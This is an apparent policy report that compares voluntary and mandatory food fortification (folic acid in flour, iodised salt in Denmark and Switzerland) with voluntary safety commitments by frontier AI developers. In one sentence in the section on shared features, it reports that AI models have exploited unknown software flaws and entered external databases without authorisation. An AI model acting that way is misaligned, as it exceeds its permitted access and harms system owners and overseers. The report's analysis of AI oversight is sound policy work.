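# When voluntary safety commitments fail and mandates become necessary: evidence from food fortification and AI

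## Two problems with the same shape: fortified food and AI safety promises

Food fortification means adding vitamins or minerals to a food during manufacture to improve public health, such as iodine to salt or folic acid to flour. Some countries legally require every producer to add the nutrient. Others only permit or encourage it, and each producer decides. A number of countries have tried both approaches, often one after the other, and researchers have measured how much of the nutrient reached people and how it affected their health.

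Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have promised to check them for dangerous abilities and to hold them back if the danger is too great. At first, no law backed these promises. A voluntary commitment of this kind is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. Food producers have made and broken such promises for much longer, so there is a record of which ones held and what changed when governments made them law.

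### Folic acid and iodine

Fortification works through foods that people already eat. WHO's *Food fortification* (2022) lists oils and fats, milk, sugar, salt, rice, and wheat or maize flour as the foods usually fortified. Fortification appeals to governments because it is cheap for what it achieves and nobody has to change their habits, two reasons given in the OECD's *Public consultation on the draft good practice principles* (2026). By October 2024, over 143 countries required fortification of at least one staple, according to Nutrition Connect, a nutrition policy website.

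Folic acid is the synthetic form of folate, a B vitamin that the body uses to make new cells. An embryo needs folate to form the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spine. If the tube fails to close, the embryo has a neural tube defect. The most severe form, anencephaly, is fatal, while spina bifida can paralyse the legs and cause incontinence, according to *Folic Acid Food Fortification*, a 2011 history. *Public health failure in the prevention of neural tube defects*, a 2018 paper, estimates that these defects affect about one or two in every thousand pregnancies.

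The neural tube normally closes between 21 and 28 days after conception, according to a 2026 systematic review, *Does previous pregnancy experience improve folic acid supplementation uptake?* A period is due roughly two weeks after conception, so even a woman who tests on the first possible day has only a week or two before the tube closes, and many women find out later. About half of pregnancies in the United States are unintended, according to *About Folic Acid*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC therefore advises every woman who could become pregnant to take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day, whether or not she plans to have a child.

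Two large randomised trials in the 1990s showed that folic acid lowers the risk, one in women who had already had an affected pregnancy and the other in women who had not. Nobody knows the exact mechanism, but the effect is not in serious doubt. Many women do not follow the advice to take folic acid, according to *Folic acid* (2006), a review in *The Lancet*, and the groups most likely to miss out are young women, women with little schooling and women whose pregnancies are unplanned. Fortified flour avoids this problem because women eat it before they have any reason to think about folate. Folic acid also suits flour because it survives cooking, and the body absorbs it about twice as well as the natural folate in food.

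The thyroid, a gland in the neck, needs iodine to make two hormones that govern growth. When iodine runs short, the gland works harder to capture it and may swell into a goitre. The fetus suffers the worst harm, through a process Skeaff (2011) describes in *Iodine Deficiency in Pregnancy*. From the second half of the first trimester, the fetal brain needs thyroid hormone from the mother to grow. The fetus starts making its own around the beginning of the second trimester, but its reserves stay low until birth. If the mother lacks iodine, her thyroid adapts by trapping more of it and shifting production towards the hormone that uses less, so her own tests can look normal while the fetus goes short.

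Severe iodine deficiency causes cretinism, a profound intellectual disability often accompanied by deafness and impaired movement. Reported IQs are around 30. Where cretinism is common, about 5 to 15 percent of the other children have IQs between 50 and 69. There is strong evidence that iodine prevents this harm. In a trial in Papua New Guinea in the 1960s, injections of iodised oil before conception or early in pregnancy reduced the number of children with cretinism. A meta-analysis of Chinese studies estimated that untreated severe deficiency lowers IQ by 8.7 points.

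There is much less evidence on milder iodine shortages. Skeaff found only two studies of development in the children of moderately deficient mothers, both small and non-randomised, and none for mild deficiency. This matters for the cases from rich countries, where any shortage is usually mild. Fortification there protects against goitre and thyroid disease, and is also a precaution against harm to children's brains that researchers had not established when she wrote.

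Researchers assess a population's iodine supply by testing urine, because people excrete more than 90 percent of the iodine they swallow that way within two days. On the usual scale, set out by Zimmermann and Andersson (2021) in *Global perspectives in endocrinology*, a median of 100 to 299 micrograms per litre among schoolchildren indicates an adequate supply, 50 to 99 mild deficiency, 20 to 49 moderate deficiency and below 20 severe deficiency. Too much iodine is also harmful, so a median of 300 or more counts as excessive. Pregnant women need a median of at least 150. The scale applies only to groups. One person's intake varies so much from day to day that estimating an adult's iodine status to within 20 percent takes samples from about ten different days, so a shopper has no practical way to learn whether she is deficient.

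### From advice to mandate

A government that wants more folic acid or iodine in people's diets has roughly four policies to choose from. It can give advice and leave the choice to individuals. It can permit producers to add the nutrient, and those that do are often motivated by a health claim that helps sell the product. It can agree a code with industry that sets a target, such as bakers fortifying half of all packaged bread by a certain year, but has no penalty for missing it. Or it can pass a mandate, which legally requires every producer within its scope to fortify.

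Voluntary fortification includes both permission to fortify and industry codes, since each producer still makes the choice under either one. A country can also use several policies at once. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Folic acid* (2026), the United Kingdom has long allowed manufacturers to add folic acid to foods such as breakfast cereals, requires it in non-wholemeal wheat flour from December 2026, and still advises women to take folic acid tablets.

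WHO frames the choice between a voluntary scheme and a mandate in terms of how certain a government can be that a given food will contain a given amount of the nutrient year after year. The Codex Alimentarius, the international collection of food standards, ties the decision to public health need, according to a summary by The George Institute (2024), a medical research organisation. WHO's longer list of practical considerations includes how many large, centralised companies make the food. Ten big mills can reach an agreement and check that they all keep it, which is harder to imagine for several thousand small ones.

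A mandate also needs enforcement through inspection, testing and penalties. The Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition, a foundation that promotes fortification, acknowledged in *Food fortification* (2018) that good-quality fortified food is often scarce even where the law requires it.

### What AI companies promise

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers need a measurable criterion, so they use the amount of computation that goes into training. California's law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and imposes the heaviest duties on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

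The promises themselves have a fairly standard content by now. Sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced. Four of the undertakings in it recur in most later documents:

- Testing: the company examines a model for dangerous abilities before release and, where appropriate, during training. Part of this is red-teaming, in which people try to make the model do harm.
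- Security of model weights: the weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The company guards them against outside thieves and its own staff.
- Reporting: the company publishes what the model can do, where it fails and which uses are inappropriate.
- Stopping conditions: the company sets thresholds of risk in advance and undertakes not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below them.

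Companies publish these commitments in safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes all three as requiring stronger security and tighter limits on release when a model reaches a capability threshold.

The value of a stopping condition depends on its wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives half marks to one framework that clearly states that development will halt. The company has to halt only if it has not yet specified its safeguards for the most dangerous level of capability, and it does not have to show that those safeguards work. The halt also comes only after a model has crossed the threshold, when the dangerous model already exists.

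### What the two problems share

Fortifying food and keeping AI safety promises both put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors skip the work. A mill has to buy the folic acid and the equipment to mix it in, and an AI developer has to commit staff and computing power to safety and sometimes gives up weeks of lead over a rival. GAIN (2024) argues for strong regulation of fortified food partly because a rule that holds all producers to the same standard gives them a level playing field.

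Much of the benefit of fortifying food goes to people other than the buyer. In Britain 99 percent of households buy bread, yet neural tube defects affect one or two pregnancies in a thousand, so hardly any of a bakery's customers will have a pregnancy that fortification protects. The person who gains most is a child not yet conceived. The harms that AI safety work aims to prevent can also affect outsiders. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model giving expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, or carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The victims of either need never have used the model. Some damage to outsiders has already happened. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into external databases without authorisation. Economists call an effect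 on people outside the transaction an externality, and markets tend to supply too little of anything whose benefits are mostly external.

In both cases, buyers get some of the benefit themselves. People who buy iodised salt protect their own thyroids as well as their children, and businesses that pay for AI want a model that does not leak their data or damage their systems. Companies will therefore do some fortification and safety work for commercial reasons. Commitments are useful for the remaining work, which no customer is paying for.

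Buyers also cannot see whether the company did the work. British flour will contain 0.25 milligrams of folic acid per 100 grams. The ingredients list has to mention it, but shoppers cannot check the amount in the bag. Chatbot users are in an even worse position, because they cannot tell from the answers whether the developer ran the tests it promised or how hard the testers tried. A company that does the work badly will lose few customers for it, at least until something goes wrong.

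The similarities above between flour mills and AI developers are a reason to look at the food evidence, but they don't prove that it applies to AI. The report examines the limits of the analogy after presenting the cases from both fields.

### Four ways a voluntary commitment falls short

The simplest failure is that companies don't join. Coverage is the share of the relevant food supply, or of the relevant AI companies and models, that a commitment or law reaches. A code that only the larger bakeries sign has low coverage if small bakeries make most of the bread.

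Companies can also join and do less than they promised. Dose is how much of what was promised or required arrives where the measure applies. For food this is a laboratory reading, and the World Health Organization's range for salt is 15 to 40 parts of iodine per million. Published figures often don't separate coverage from dose. The widely quoted estimate that 88 percent of the world's people use iodised salt counts salt with any iodine in it, as Zimmermann and Andersson point out. There is no such reading for AI. The closest equivalent is the share of the promised testing, security work and reporting that a company carried out, which is a cruder measure that people will disagree about.

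The two combine in a simple formula:

delivered share = coverage × (actual dose / promised dose)

In a hypothetical country, millers agree to a voluntary code of 200 micrograms of folic acid per 100 grams of flour. Mills that grind 60 percent of the flour sign up, and tests find an average of 150 micrograms in their flour. The delivered share is 0.60 × (150 / 200) = 0.45, so the public receives 45 percent of the folic acid it would get if every mill joined and complied. A mandate that reached every mill but left them adding only 90 micrograms would deliver the same share. Because this share is an average, the women who most need folic acid may be getting none if the mills that stayed out supply the poorest districts.

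Companies can drop a commitment after a good start. Iodine programmes can decline even when a law supports them. Zimmermann and Andersson cite Vietnam and Cambodia as recent examples, in Cambodia's case after UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, stopped supplying the iodine compound. Voluntary promises are easier to abandon. Signatories to the Seoul commitments may let their approaches "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, so a company can weaken its own safety framework and still technically comply.

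The remaining failure is that outsiders cannot check whether a commitment is being kept, even if it has full coverage and a full dose. Checking food mostly takes money and will, since an inspector can buy a bag of flour and send it to a laboratory. AI is harder to check because much of the work happens inside the company before release. The Seoul signatories may also withhold details from the public where disclosure would raise risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, though they promised to share more with governments. California's legislators concluded in 2025 that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, and gave this as a reason to make reporting compulsory. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach behind that law as trusting the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions, while giving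 public bodies the power to verify their claims.

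## What comparisons across many countries show

Researchers have compared countries that rely on voluntary fortification with countries that mandate it, looking at folic acid, iodised salt and wheat flour. Each time, the countries with mandates were well ahead, partly because of the law and partly because the countries differ in other ways.

### Folic acid in 193 countries

The largest comparison, *Global heterogeneity in folic acid fortification policies* (Quinn, Halsey and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2023), sorted 193 countries by their policies in July 2023. A country counted as mandatory if it required producers to add a set amount of folic acid to a staple, usually wheat flour, maize flour or rice. It counted as voluntary if it had national guidance for manufacturers on adding folic acid, and as having no fortification if it had no legislation of either kind.

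By this definition, a country could count as "voluntary" even if no producer had promised anything. Most of Europe is in the group because the European Union introduced standards for voluntary fortification in 2006. China is in it because a 2012 law permits fortification, though the country has not fully put that law into practice. So the Oxford results are mostly evidence about permitting fortification, and only weak evidence about industry codes with targets.

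Quinn and colleagues then collected 108 surveys of folate in blood plasma, covering about 318,000 people aged 15 or over, and grouped them by type of fortification. For neural tube defects they took studies from 75 countries out of a 2016 review and sorted them by the policy in force in that country and year. The averages came out as follows, with folate in nanomoles per litre:

| Policy | Countries | Share of world population | Folate, any test | Folate, microbiological test | Neural tube defects per 10,000 births |
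|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 69 | 32% | 35.6 | 46.0 | 4.19 |
| Voluntary | 47 | 53% | 20.5 | 24.9 | 7.61 |
| None | 77 | 15% | 16.5 | 14.0 | 9.66 |

Defects were 57 percent rarer under mandates and 21 percent rarer under voluntary fortification than with no fortification. Only 34 of the surveys used the microbiological test, which measures how well bacteria that need folate grow in a blood sample and is more reliable than the alternatives. Dose explains part of the gap in folate. The median standard was 1.80 milligrams per kilogram of food in countries with mandates and 0.30 in countries with voluntary fortification, so a voluntary country would usually have delivered less even if every mill took part.

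Quinn and colleagues also counted how many surveys found an average above 25 nanomoles per litre, a level associated with a much lower risk of defects. All the American and Australian surveys taken under mandates found averages above that level, compared with 15 percent of the European surveys and 7 percent of the Chinese ones. The announcement by Oxford Population Health, the department that ran the study, incorrectly described these percentages as shares of countries rather than surveys.

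The policies therefore differ by region, and so do diets, genes and the use of vitamin pills. In the Chinese surveys, average folate rose from 13.2 to 20.1 after 2012, although fortification had barely begun. This was slightly more than the rise in Europe after 2006, from 15.2 to 21.4. Whatever raised folate in China may also have raised it in Europe, so it is hard to know how much of the European rise came from voluntary fortification. The rise in the Americas and Australia, from 18.2 to 33.9, is too large to explain this way.

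The Oxford team also looked at strokes, because folic acid lowers homocysteine, a substance in the blood that researchers have linked to stroke. They compared stroke death rates in the United States, which has a mandate, with those in Britain and China. Rates fell in all three countries, and the trend did not change when fortification began. Among men aged 40 to 79, stroke deaths per 100,000 fell between 1990 and 2020 from 117 to 67 in the United States, from 219 to 54 in Britain and from 601 to 343 in China. However, a randomised trial in China found that folic acid cut strokes by 20 percent among adults with high blood pressure. A comparison of only three countries could easily miss a real benefit, because stroke has so many other causes.

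### Iodised salt and flour by type of law

*Micronutrient Fortification (Iron and Salt Iodization)* (Horton, Mannar and Wesley, 2008) contains the most quoted figures on salt. Household use of iodised salt rose from 49 to 72 percent in a decade under mandatory laws, and from 40 to 49 percent under voluntary schemes. The figures draw on a UNICEF database of 117 developing countries, 55 of which had legislation by 2005, so the decade is roughly 1995 to 2005. Countries with mandates reached 45 percent of the households that had not been using iodised salt, and the others reached 15 percent.

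It is less clear who "the others" were. Horton and colleagues describe them as countries with a voluntary approach. UNICEF's *Sustainable Elimination of Iodine Deficiency* (2008) describes the same pattern, without the percentages, but contrasts countries with and without legislation. Some of the slower group may have had no real programme, which would make voluntary schemes look worse than they were. The averages from the start and end of the decade may also cover different countries, because the number with no data on salt fell from 66 to 34 between UNICEF's two rounds of statistics.

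Since then mandates have become the norm. Zimmermann and Andersson counted 124 countries with mandatory salt laws and at least 21 with voluntary ones. They also report that most of the voluntary countries get enough iodine at the national level, which complicates the case for mandates. UNICEF's *Worldwide, 89 per cent of people consume iodized salt* gives the newest global estimate, which is for 2020 and again counts salt with any iodine in it.

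The contrast is much starker for flour. *Mandatory policy* (Zimmerman, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) used 2013 data from the Food Fortification Initiative, a partnership that campaigns for fortified grain. In the 76 countries with mandates, mills fortified 90 percent of industrially milled wheat flour with at least iron or folic acid. In the 14 countries where some mills fortified voluntarily, they fortified 5 percent. Most of the paper's authors worked for the Initiative, whose backers include the grain and food companies Cargill and General Mills. They have an interest in promoting mandates, but the gap is too wide to be the result of a biased count.

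But Zimmerman and colleagues also report that seven countries voluntarily fortified at least half of their flour. If those seven are among the 14, the pooled figure can be as low as 5 percent only because the other countries mill far more flour. Voluntary fortification worked in some small countries but failed in the big ones. Every documented case of lasting national success was in a country that had four mills or fewer or imported all its flour. Usually a single company owned the mills and its managers believed in fortification.

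Elsewhere, commercial pressure discouraged fortification. Doruk, a Turkish milling company, fortified its flour voluntarily before 2008 and spent heavily on advertising it. Its market share did not grow, and it eventually stopped fortifying all but a few products. In the Philippines, the government created a seal for voluntarily fortified foods, but most families could not afford the foods that carried it. Doses also varied: labels on American breakfast cereals, which manufacturers fortify by choice, could list anywhere from 4 to 100 percent of a day's folic acid per serving.

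The 90 and 5 percent figures are more than a decade old, and the share of flour and rice fortified worldwide has hardly changed since. Mills fortified 31 percent of the world's industrially milled wheat flour in 2013 and 31.6 percent in 2025, according to the Food Fortification Initiative's *Global Progress*. For wheat flour, maize flour and rice together, the Initiative's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 23.3 percent, slightly less than the year before. Since 2013, the number of countries with a wheat flour mandate has risen from 76 to 85, by the Initiative's count of August 2026. The additional mandates did little to raise the fortified share, perhaps because the newer ones cover small markets or because governments enforce them weakly.

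### How countries with mandates differ from the rest

Confounding means that something other than the law affects both which countries pass a mandate and how well they do afterwards. Wealth is the obvious candidate, since 33 of the 47 voluntary countries in the Oxford data are high-income, against only 9 of the 69 with mandates. Richer countries tend to have better diets and better care in pregnancy, so the voluntary group should have had fewer defects, but it had more. Wealth is therefore unlikely to explain why the mandate countries did better, though the poorest mandate countries are also the least likely to have contributed any defect data.

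The structure of the industry probably matters more. Horton and colleagues put the cost of iodising salt at about 5 US cents per person a year for large producers and 10 cents for small plants. A country that gets its salt from a few large producers can get a mandate obeyed, and might have reached high coverage without one. The flour figures also leave out grain that people grind at home or in village mills. In 2008 about a fifth of India's flour went through large roller mills, so a mandate that reached 90 percent of that flour would have covered about 18 percent of the country's total.

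Any comparison of health across countries is biased against mandates, because countries that adopted them tended to start with worse deficiency. This is partly because WHO and UNICEF recommended compulsory iodisation in 1994 for countries with demonstrated deficiency. A country that already got plenty of iodine from milk had less need of a law. This may be why so many countries with voluntary iodisation have enough iodine, and their success is therefore weak evidence of what voluntary schemes achieve where people are deficient. People also get iodine from sources other than salt. In Djibouti fewer than 2 percent of salt samples contained enough iodine, yet the population gets too much because the groundwater is high in it.

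Governments that pass a mandate usually take other measures at the same time. Iran made iodisation compulsory in 1992 and also ran a large education campaign. Inspectors test salt in city markets every three months, and salt in every rural household is tested once a year. Household use of adequately iodised salt rose above 98 percent, which UNICEF credits to sustained political will. No cross-country average can separate the effect of a law from the effect of a government committed enough to pass and enforce it.

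Countries also count neural tube defects differently. Where prenatal screening is common, many women end affected pregnancies, and the statistics miss those defects unless a registry records the terminations. That makes rich countries with voluntary policies look healthier than they are. Where hospitals are few, babies with defects die unrecorded, which does the same for some poorer countries with mandates. These errors bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody knows their net effect. Quinn and colleagues report narrow margins of error, such as 4.11 to 4.28 for the mandate group, but those margins reflect only chance variation, not miscounting or confounding. They say that their design cannot establish cause.

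### The 2020 dispute in *Nutrients*

In a 2020 paper in *Nutrients*, Murphy and Westmark of the University of Wisconsin–Madison found no significant association between national fortification and the prevalence of defects, the opposite of what Oxford later concluded. They took defect rates and fortification levels from the Food Fortification Initiative's country profiles. The 70 countries that fortified at least one cereal grain with folic acid averaged 13.30 defects per 10,000 births, and the 116 that fortified none averaged 13.32.

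Kancherla and colleagues replied in the same journal that the paper had committed an ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. They had more specific complaints as well:

- The defect rates were mostly estimates from a model, meant to give policymakers a rough idea of the burden. They were too low for many countries that do not monitor birth defects.
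- The amount of folic acid that a country adds to flour says little about how much people eat, which depends on how much flour is available and how many people buy it.
- The analysis ignored whether fortification was mandatory or voluntary, when it began, and how many affected pregnancies ended in termination or stillbirth.

The critics knew the data well. One of them, Blencowe, had led the work behind most of the defect estimates, and another, Pachón, worked for the Food Fortification Initiative.

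In their *Reply to "The Fallacy of Using Administrative Data"* (2020), Murphy and Westmark rightly denied committing the ecological fallacy, since both their data and their conclusion concerned populations. They pointed out that campaigners use the same estimates to argue for mandates, and that studies showing a fall in defects after fortification often lack a comparison group and ignore declines that had already begun. Chile and Costa Rica, two often-cited examples, were growing richer at the same time. In Murphy and Westmark's own analysis, defects were over 30 percent less common in the fifth of countries with the best social and economic conditions than in the fifth with the worst.

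To answer the complaint about coverage, they used a dataset that Kancherla herself had published. Among 33 countries where fortification reached at least 91 percent of its target population, they found only a very weak link between folic acid intake and defects (regression coefficient −0.0075). This is a poor test of whether fortification works, because all 33 countries already had it. Quinn and colleagues cite studies in which each doubling of folate in red blood cells roughly halves the risk, so an extra 50 micrograms lowers the risk much more for women with very little folate than for women who already have plenty. Comparing well-supplied countries with each other leaves out the range where the benefit is greatest.

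Murphy and Westmark looked at countries with high abortion rates. The six without a mandate averaged 14.17 defects per 10,000 births, which suggested to them that terminations were not distorting the results. But Bulgaria, at 30, and China, at 19, raise that average. The other four, Russia, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Estonia, range from 7 to 10, well below the global average of about 13, as one would expect if terminations were hiding defects.

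With 186 countries, their analysis would probably have detected a true difference of about two defects per 10,000 if the estimates were accurate. The estimates are the weak point. If a country does not count its birth defects, a model fills in the figure, which can reflect the effect of fortification only if the model allows for it. The Oxford researchers instead used published prevalence studies, accounted for the year, and separated mandates from voluntary policies. Their comparison is better, but it is still exposed to Murphy and Westmark's main objection, that countries differ in many ways at once. The figure of 57 percent fewer defects under mandates is best read as a rough indication. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, rated the evidence that fortification reduces neural tube defects as low certainty.

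It is much more certain that mandates help than how much they help. The randomised trials had already shown that folic acid reduces neural tube defects, and blood folate is far higher where flour must contain it. Changes within a single country are also useful evidence, because its wealth, diet and milling industry change little in a few months. In Australia, the share of hospital blood samples with low folate fell from 9.3 to 2.1 percent within a year of the 2009 mandate. Zimmerman and colleagues report that in Oman, a campaign urging women to take folic acid had little effect on these defects. After the country began fortifying flour by law, spina bifida fell from 3.17 to 0.96 per 1,000 births. In Vietnam, household use of adequately iodised salt rose from 33 to 93 percent between about 1995 and 2005. The government then weakened its mandate, salt without iodine returned to the market,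 and by 2013–14 schoolchildren were mildly deficient in iodine.

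## Iodized salt in Denmark, Switzerland and Germany

Denmark, Switzerland and Germany are easier to compare than the countries in pooled figures, which have very different diets and industries. All three are rich and close to each other, their people eat most of their salt in bread, sausage, cheese and ready meals, and each has at some point let producers decide whether to use iodised salt. Denmark replaced this voluntary approach with a mandate after about 18 months. Switzerland has relied on voluntary iodisation for a century, mostly with success. Germany still relies on it, but food makers are using less iodised salt and many people now get too little iodine.

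### Denmark

Selling iodised salt was illegal in Denmark from 1974 until June 1998 because the country banned fortified foods that had no proven health benefit (Nyström, Brantsæter and colleagues, 2016, *Iodine status in the Nordic countries*). Denmark did not seem to need iodised salt, since a study of 350,101 schoolchildren in 1972–73 had found no widespread goitre. Researchers discovered an iodine shortage when they examined other groups. Overactive thyroids were common among the elderly, up to a third of elderly women had a goitre, and pregnant women were short of iodine by the end of their pregnancies.

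Iodine deficiency in Denmark was partly due to geography. Tap water contains about 19 micrograms of iodine per litre in Copenhagen, in the east, but 5 in Aalborg, in the west. People in Aalborg got too little iodine even if they followed the official advice on eating fish and drinking milk, so better advice could not have solved the problem.

In 1998 the Danish food authorities started a voluntary programme to put 8 parts per million of iodine in all salt, including the salt food companies use. They wanted to raise the average adult's intake by about 50 micrograms a day, a third of the recommended 150. They kept the dose low because a sudden rise in iodine can itself cause thyroid disease. They chose to iodize all salt so that the iodine would be spread evenly across nearly the whole population (Rasmussen, Carlé and colleagues, 2008, *Iodine intake before and after mandatory iodization in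 Denmark*).

The plan depended heavily on the food industry. At 8 parts per million, a person has to eat a little over 6 grams of iodised salt a day to get 50 micrograms of iodine. Household salt makes up no more than about a tenth of the salt Danes eat. If every household had bought iodised salt and no food company had used it, the programme would have delivered roughly a tenth of the planned iodine.

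Most of the industry did not take part, and after 18 months only a small part of the salt that food companies used contained iodine. Rasmussen and colleagues give no exact share and no reason. One likely reason is that iodised salt would not have won a bakery any customers. But the law had kept the industry from using iodised salt for 24 years, so 18 months was a short trial, and the government might have got further by waiting longer.

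In 2000 the Danish government replaced the voluntary programme with a mandate for 13 parts per million of iodine in household salt and in the salt used for bread. The mandate covered less of the salt supply than the voluntary programme was meant to, but at a higher dose, so a person needed just under 4 grams of iodised salt a day to get the extra 50 micrograms of iodine. It did not apply to sausage, cheese and ready meals, or to the iodine content of imported salt and bread.

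### What the Danish monitoring found

Denmark set up a monitoring programme, the Danish Investigation of Iodine Intake and Thyroid Diseases (DanThyr), before salt iodization began there. Its researchers drew random samples from the civil register in Aalborg and Copenhagen. They chose women in four age groups between 18 and 65 and men aged 60 to 65, and tested their urine. About half of those invited took part.

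| | 1997–98 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,649 | 3,570 |
| Median iodine in urine, micrograms per litre | 61 | 101 |
| Share of people below 50 micrograms per litre | 40.0% | 20.6% |
| Median estimated iodine excreted per day, micrograms | 94 | 145 |
| The same, Aalborg, people taking no iodine supplements | 63 | 120 |
| The same, Copenhagen, people taking no iodine supplements | 94 | 140 |

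Daily iodine intake rose by 51 micrograms, almost exactly what the authorities had planned. Iodized salt is the most likely cause, because the participants' answers about their diet implied that they got as much iodine from other foods as before, and slightly fewer of them took supplements.

The mandate may not explain the whole rise. Rasmussen and colleagues calculated that bread supplied only about 20 micrograms a day. Getting the other 30 from household salt would have taken more than 2 grams of it a day, which is hard to believe if household salt is only a tenth of total salt intake. Some companies may have voluntarily used iodised salt in other foods, or the iodine content of milk may have changed, which a questionnaire about eating habits would miss.

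The surveys also cannot show what the voluntary programme achieved. The first ended on 1 June 1998, just as the programme was starting, and the second began in April 2004, after about four years of the mandate. The total change between them therefore includes any gain made between 1998 and 2000. The evidence that the voluntary programme failed is the industry's low use of iodised salt, and no urine survey from those two years supports it.

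Goitre became less of a problem as thyroid glands shrank in every group, though the decrease was only borderline significant among the youngest women in Copenhagen, whose glands were the smallest to begin with. But the extra iodine also made some people ill. After years of iodine deficiency, parts of an enlarged thyroid can start producing hormone regardless of how much the body needs, and they overproduce when iodine intake rises. The number of people with overactive thyroids rose at first, then fell well below the level before iodisation. Underactive thyroids also became more common, especially in areas where the earlier deficiency had been mild. Nyström and colleagues conclude that even small changes in iodine intake can greatly alter the pattern of thyroid disease. A mandate imposes this risk on people who did not choose it, which is a reason for a low dose and careful monitoring.

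The average also concealed iodine shortages in some groups. Women under 30 in both cities, and women aged 40 to 45 in Aalborg, still got less than the recommended 150 micrograms a day. The youngest groups gained the least because they ate the least bread and salt. People who drank little milk were also at risk. The mandate therefore did least for many women of childbearing age, for whom a shortage matters most.

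The gains then shrank. In 2008–10 the DanThyr researchers called back people from the first survey and found that women's median urinary iodine was 78 micrograms per litre, compared with 97 in the 2004–05 survey (Rasmussen, Carlé et al., 2014, *Iodine excretion has decreased in Denmark between 2004 and 2010*). The difference remained after they adjusted for age, city and education. Men's levels did not change significantly. The law was the same, and more women were taking iodine supplements. The researchers suspect the cause is milk, the most important source of iodine in the Danish diet. Its iodine content fell from 16 micrograms per 100 grams in 2000–01 to 12 in 2013.

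Adding iodine to cattle feed is voluntary in Denmark, so no rule protected milk as a source of iodine. A change on the farms that supply the dairy company Arla affects most of the country, because Arla has about 85 percent of the milk market. An agreement with Arla alone would have covered most of the supply, but Denmark had no commitment on iodine in milk.

The government raised the required iodine level in salt from 13 to 20 parts per million in 2019, about a decade after the survey that found the decline. Nobody assessed the health consequences beforehand. Jakobsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) later modelled them in *Risk–Benefit Assessment of an Increase in the Iodine Fortification Level of Foods*. They estimated that the change would cut the share of women of childbearing age who get too little iodine for pregnancy from 16 to 7 percent, and that the total gain would be about 1,600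 years of healthy life annually, nearly all from preventing low IQ in children.

That figure is probably too high. In the model, the child of any mother below the cut-off loses 7.4 IQ points, even though the shortage in Denmark is usually mild. The model also leaves out overactive and underactive thyroids, the side effects recorded in DanThyr, because the researchers lacked suitable data.

### Switzerland

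Goitre and cretinism were widespread in Switzerland before the country introduced iodised salt in 1922. Using it has always been voluntary for households and food makers, but one company, Swiss Saltworks, manages the country's salt supply and sets the prices. All the cantons (regional governments) own the company together with Liechtenstein, according to SwissCommunity's *Switzerland's salt industry is still state run*. Anyone who imports more than 50 kilograms of salt a year needs an authorisation, under the customs rules in BAZG's *Salt monopoly* (2025), and the company grants one only for salts it does not sell itself. Swissinfo's *Salt a raw material* reports that the cantons defend the monopoly partly by arguing that it allows them to add iodine and fluoride.

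Swiss Saltworks, a public monopoly, has made iodised salt the normal product and sells it at the same price as plain salt, which households are still free to buy. This is closer to a decision by one public body than to a promise by many private firms. According to *JOD* (2024), a set of answers from the Federal Food Safety and Veterinary Office (BLV), 96 percent of the population buys iodised salt, most of it also fluoridated. Coverage in homes may be somewhat lower than these sales figures suggest. *Iodine intake in the Swiss population 100 years after the introduction* (Fischer, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of 299 salt samples from children's homes, 81 percent contained an adequate dose of iodine and 15 percent contained none.

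Under Swiss federal rules, iodised salt must now contain 20 to 40 milligrams of iodine per kilogram. The actual level has been 25 since January 2014, when it was raised from 20. A commission of the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences (SAMS) monitors the evidence and advises the government. At its 2018 meeting, members unanimously supported raising the level to 30 and suggested considering 35, because the last increase had not helped women, according to SAMS's *Annual Report 2018*. The government has not followed this advice. The food safety office said in 2024 that it planned no further increase and that it was more important for as many foods as possible to contain iodised salt.

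The Swiss system is weak in food manufacturing. In 2017, 98.7 percent of the salt sold in packets and tins contained iodine, but only 61 percent of all salt sold for people to eat did, and food makers account for most of the difference. BLV's *Verwendung von jodiertem Salz in industriell verarbeiteten Lebensmitteln* (2022), a survey of product labels in leading supermarkets, found iodised salt in 34.3 percent of 769 processed foods. The share was 46.7 percent for products made in Switzerland and 9.1 percent for imports. It was 78 percent for meat products, about 15 percent for organic foods and 8 percent for vegan substitutes. By contrast, 86 percent of bakeries used iodised salt.

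Iodised and plain salt cost the same, so price cannot explain why so many food makers use plain salt. The food safety office thinks foreign producers are less aware of the issue. Rules in export markets may also discourage the use of iodised salt. France used to ban it in imported cheese and still requires extra paperwork for foods made with it, although the office says this is not a real trade barrier. The monopoly does not affect imported food, because it controls salt but not foods that contain it, such as pizza or crisps.

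It is harder to tell whether Swiss food makers are using less iodised salt than before, but their use seems to have stalled rather than collapsed. *Dietary Iodine* (2010) reports that 60 percent of Swiss processed foods contained it, compared with 34 percent in 2022. These figures may not be comparable, because the newer one counts products on supermarket shelves, including imports, and the older one may have measured something else, such as the share of salt by weight. The food safety office wrote in 2022 that sales were tending to shift towards plain salt. But Swiss Saltworks' sales figures look flatter, with 61 percent iodised in 2017 and 60 percent in 2018, and Fischer and colleagues cite a 2021 figure of 60 percent.

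The authorities have tried to persuade food makers to use more iodised salt. SAMS's *Annual Report 2017* predicted slow progress and noted that recent efforts to promote it had not improved sales. In February 2024 the food safety office planned a round table with the industry on the subject.

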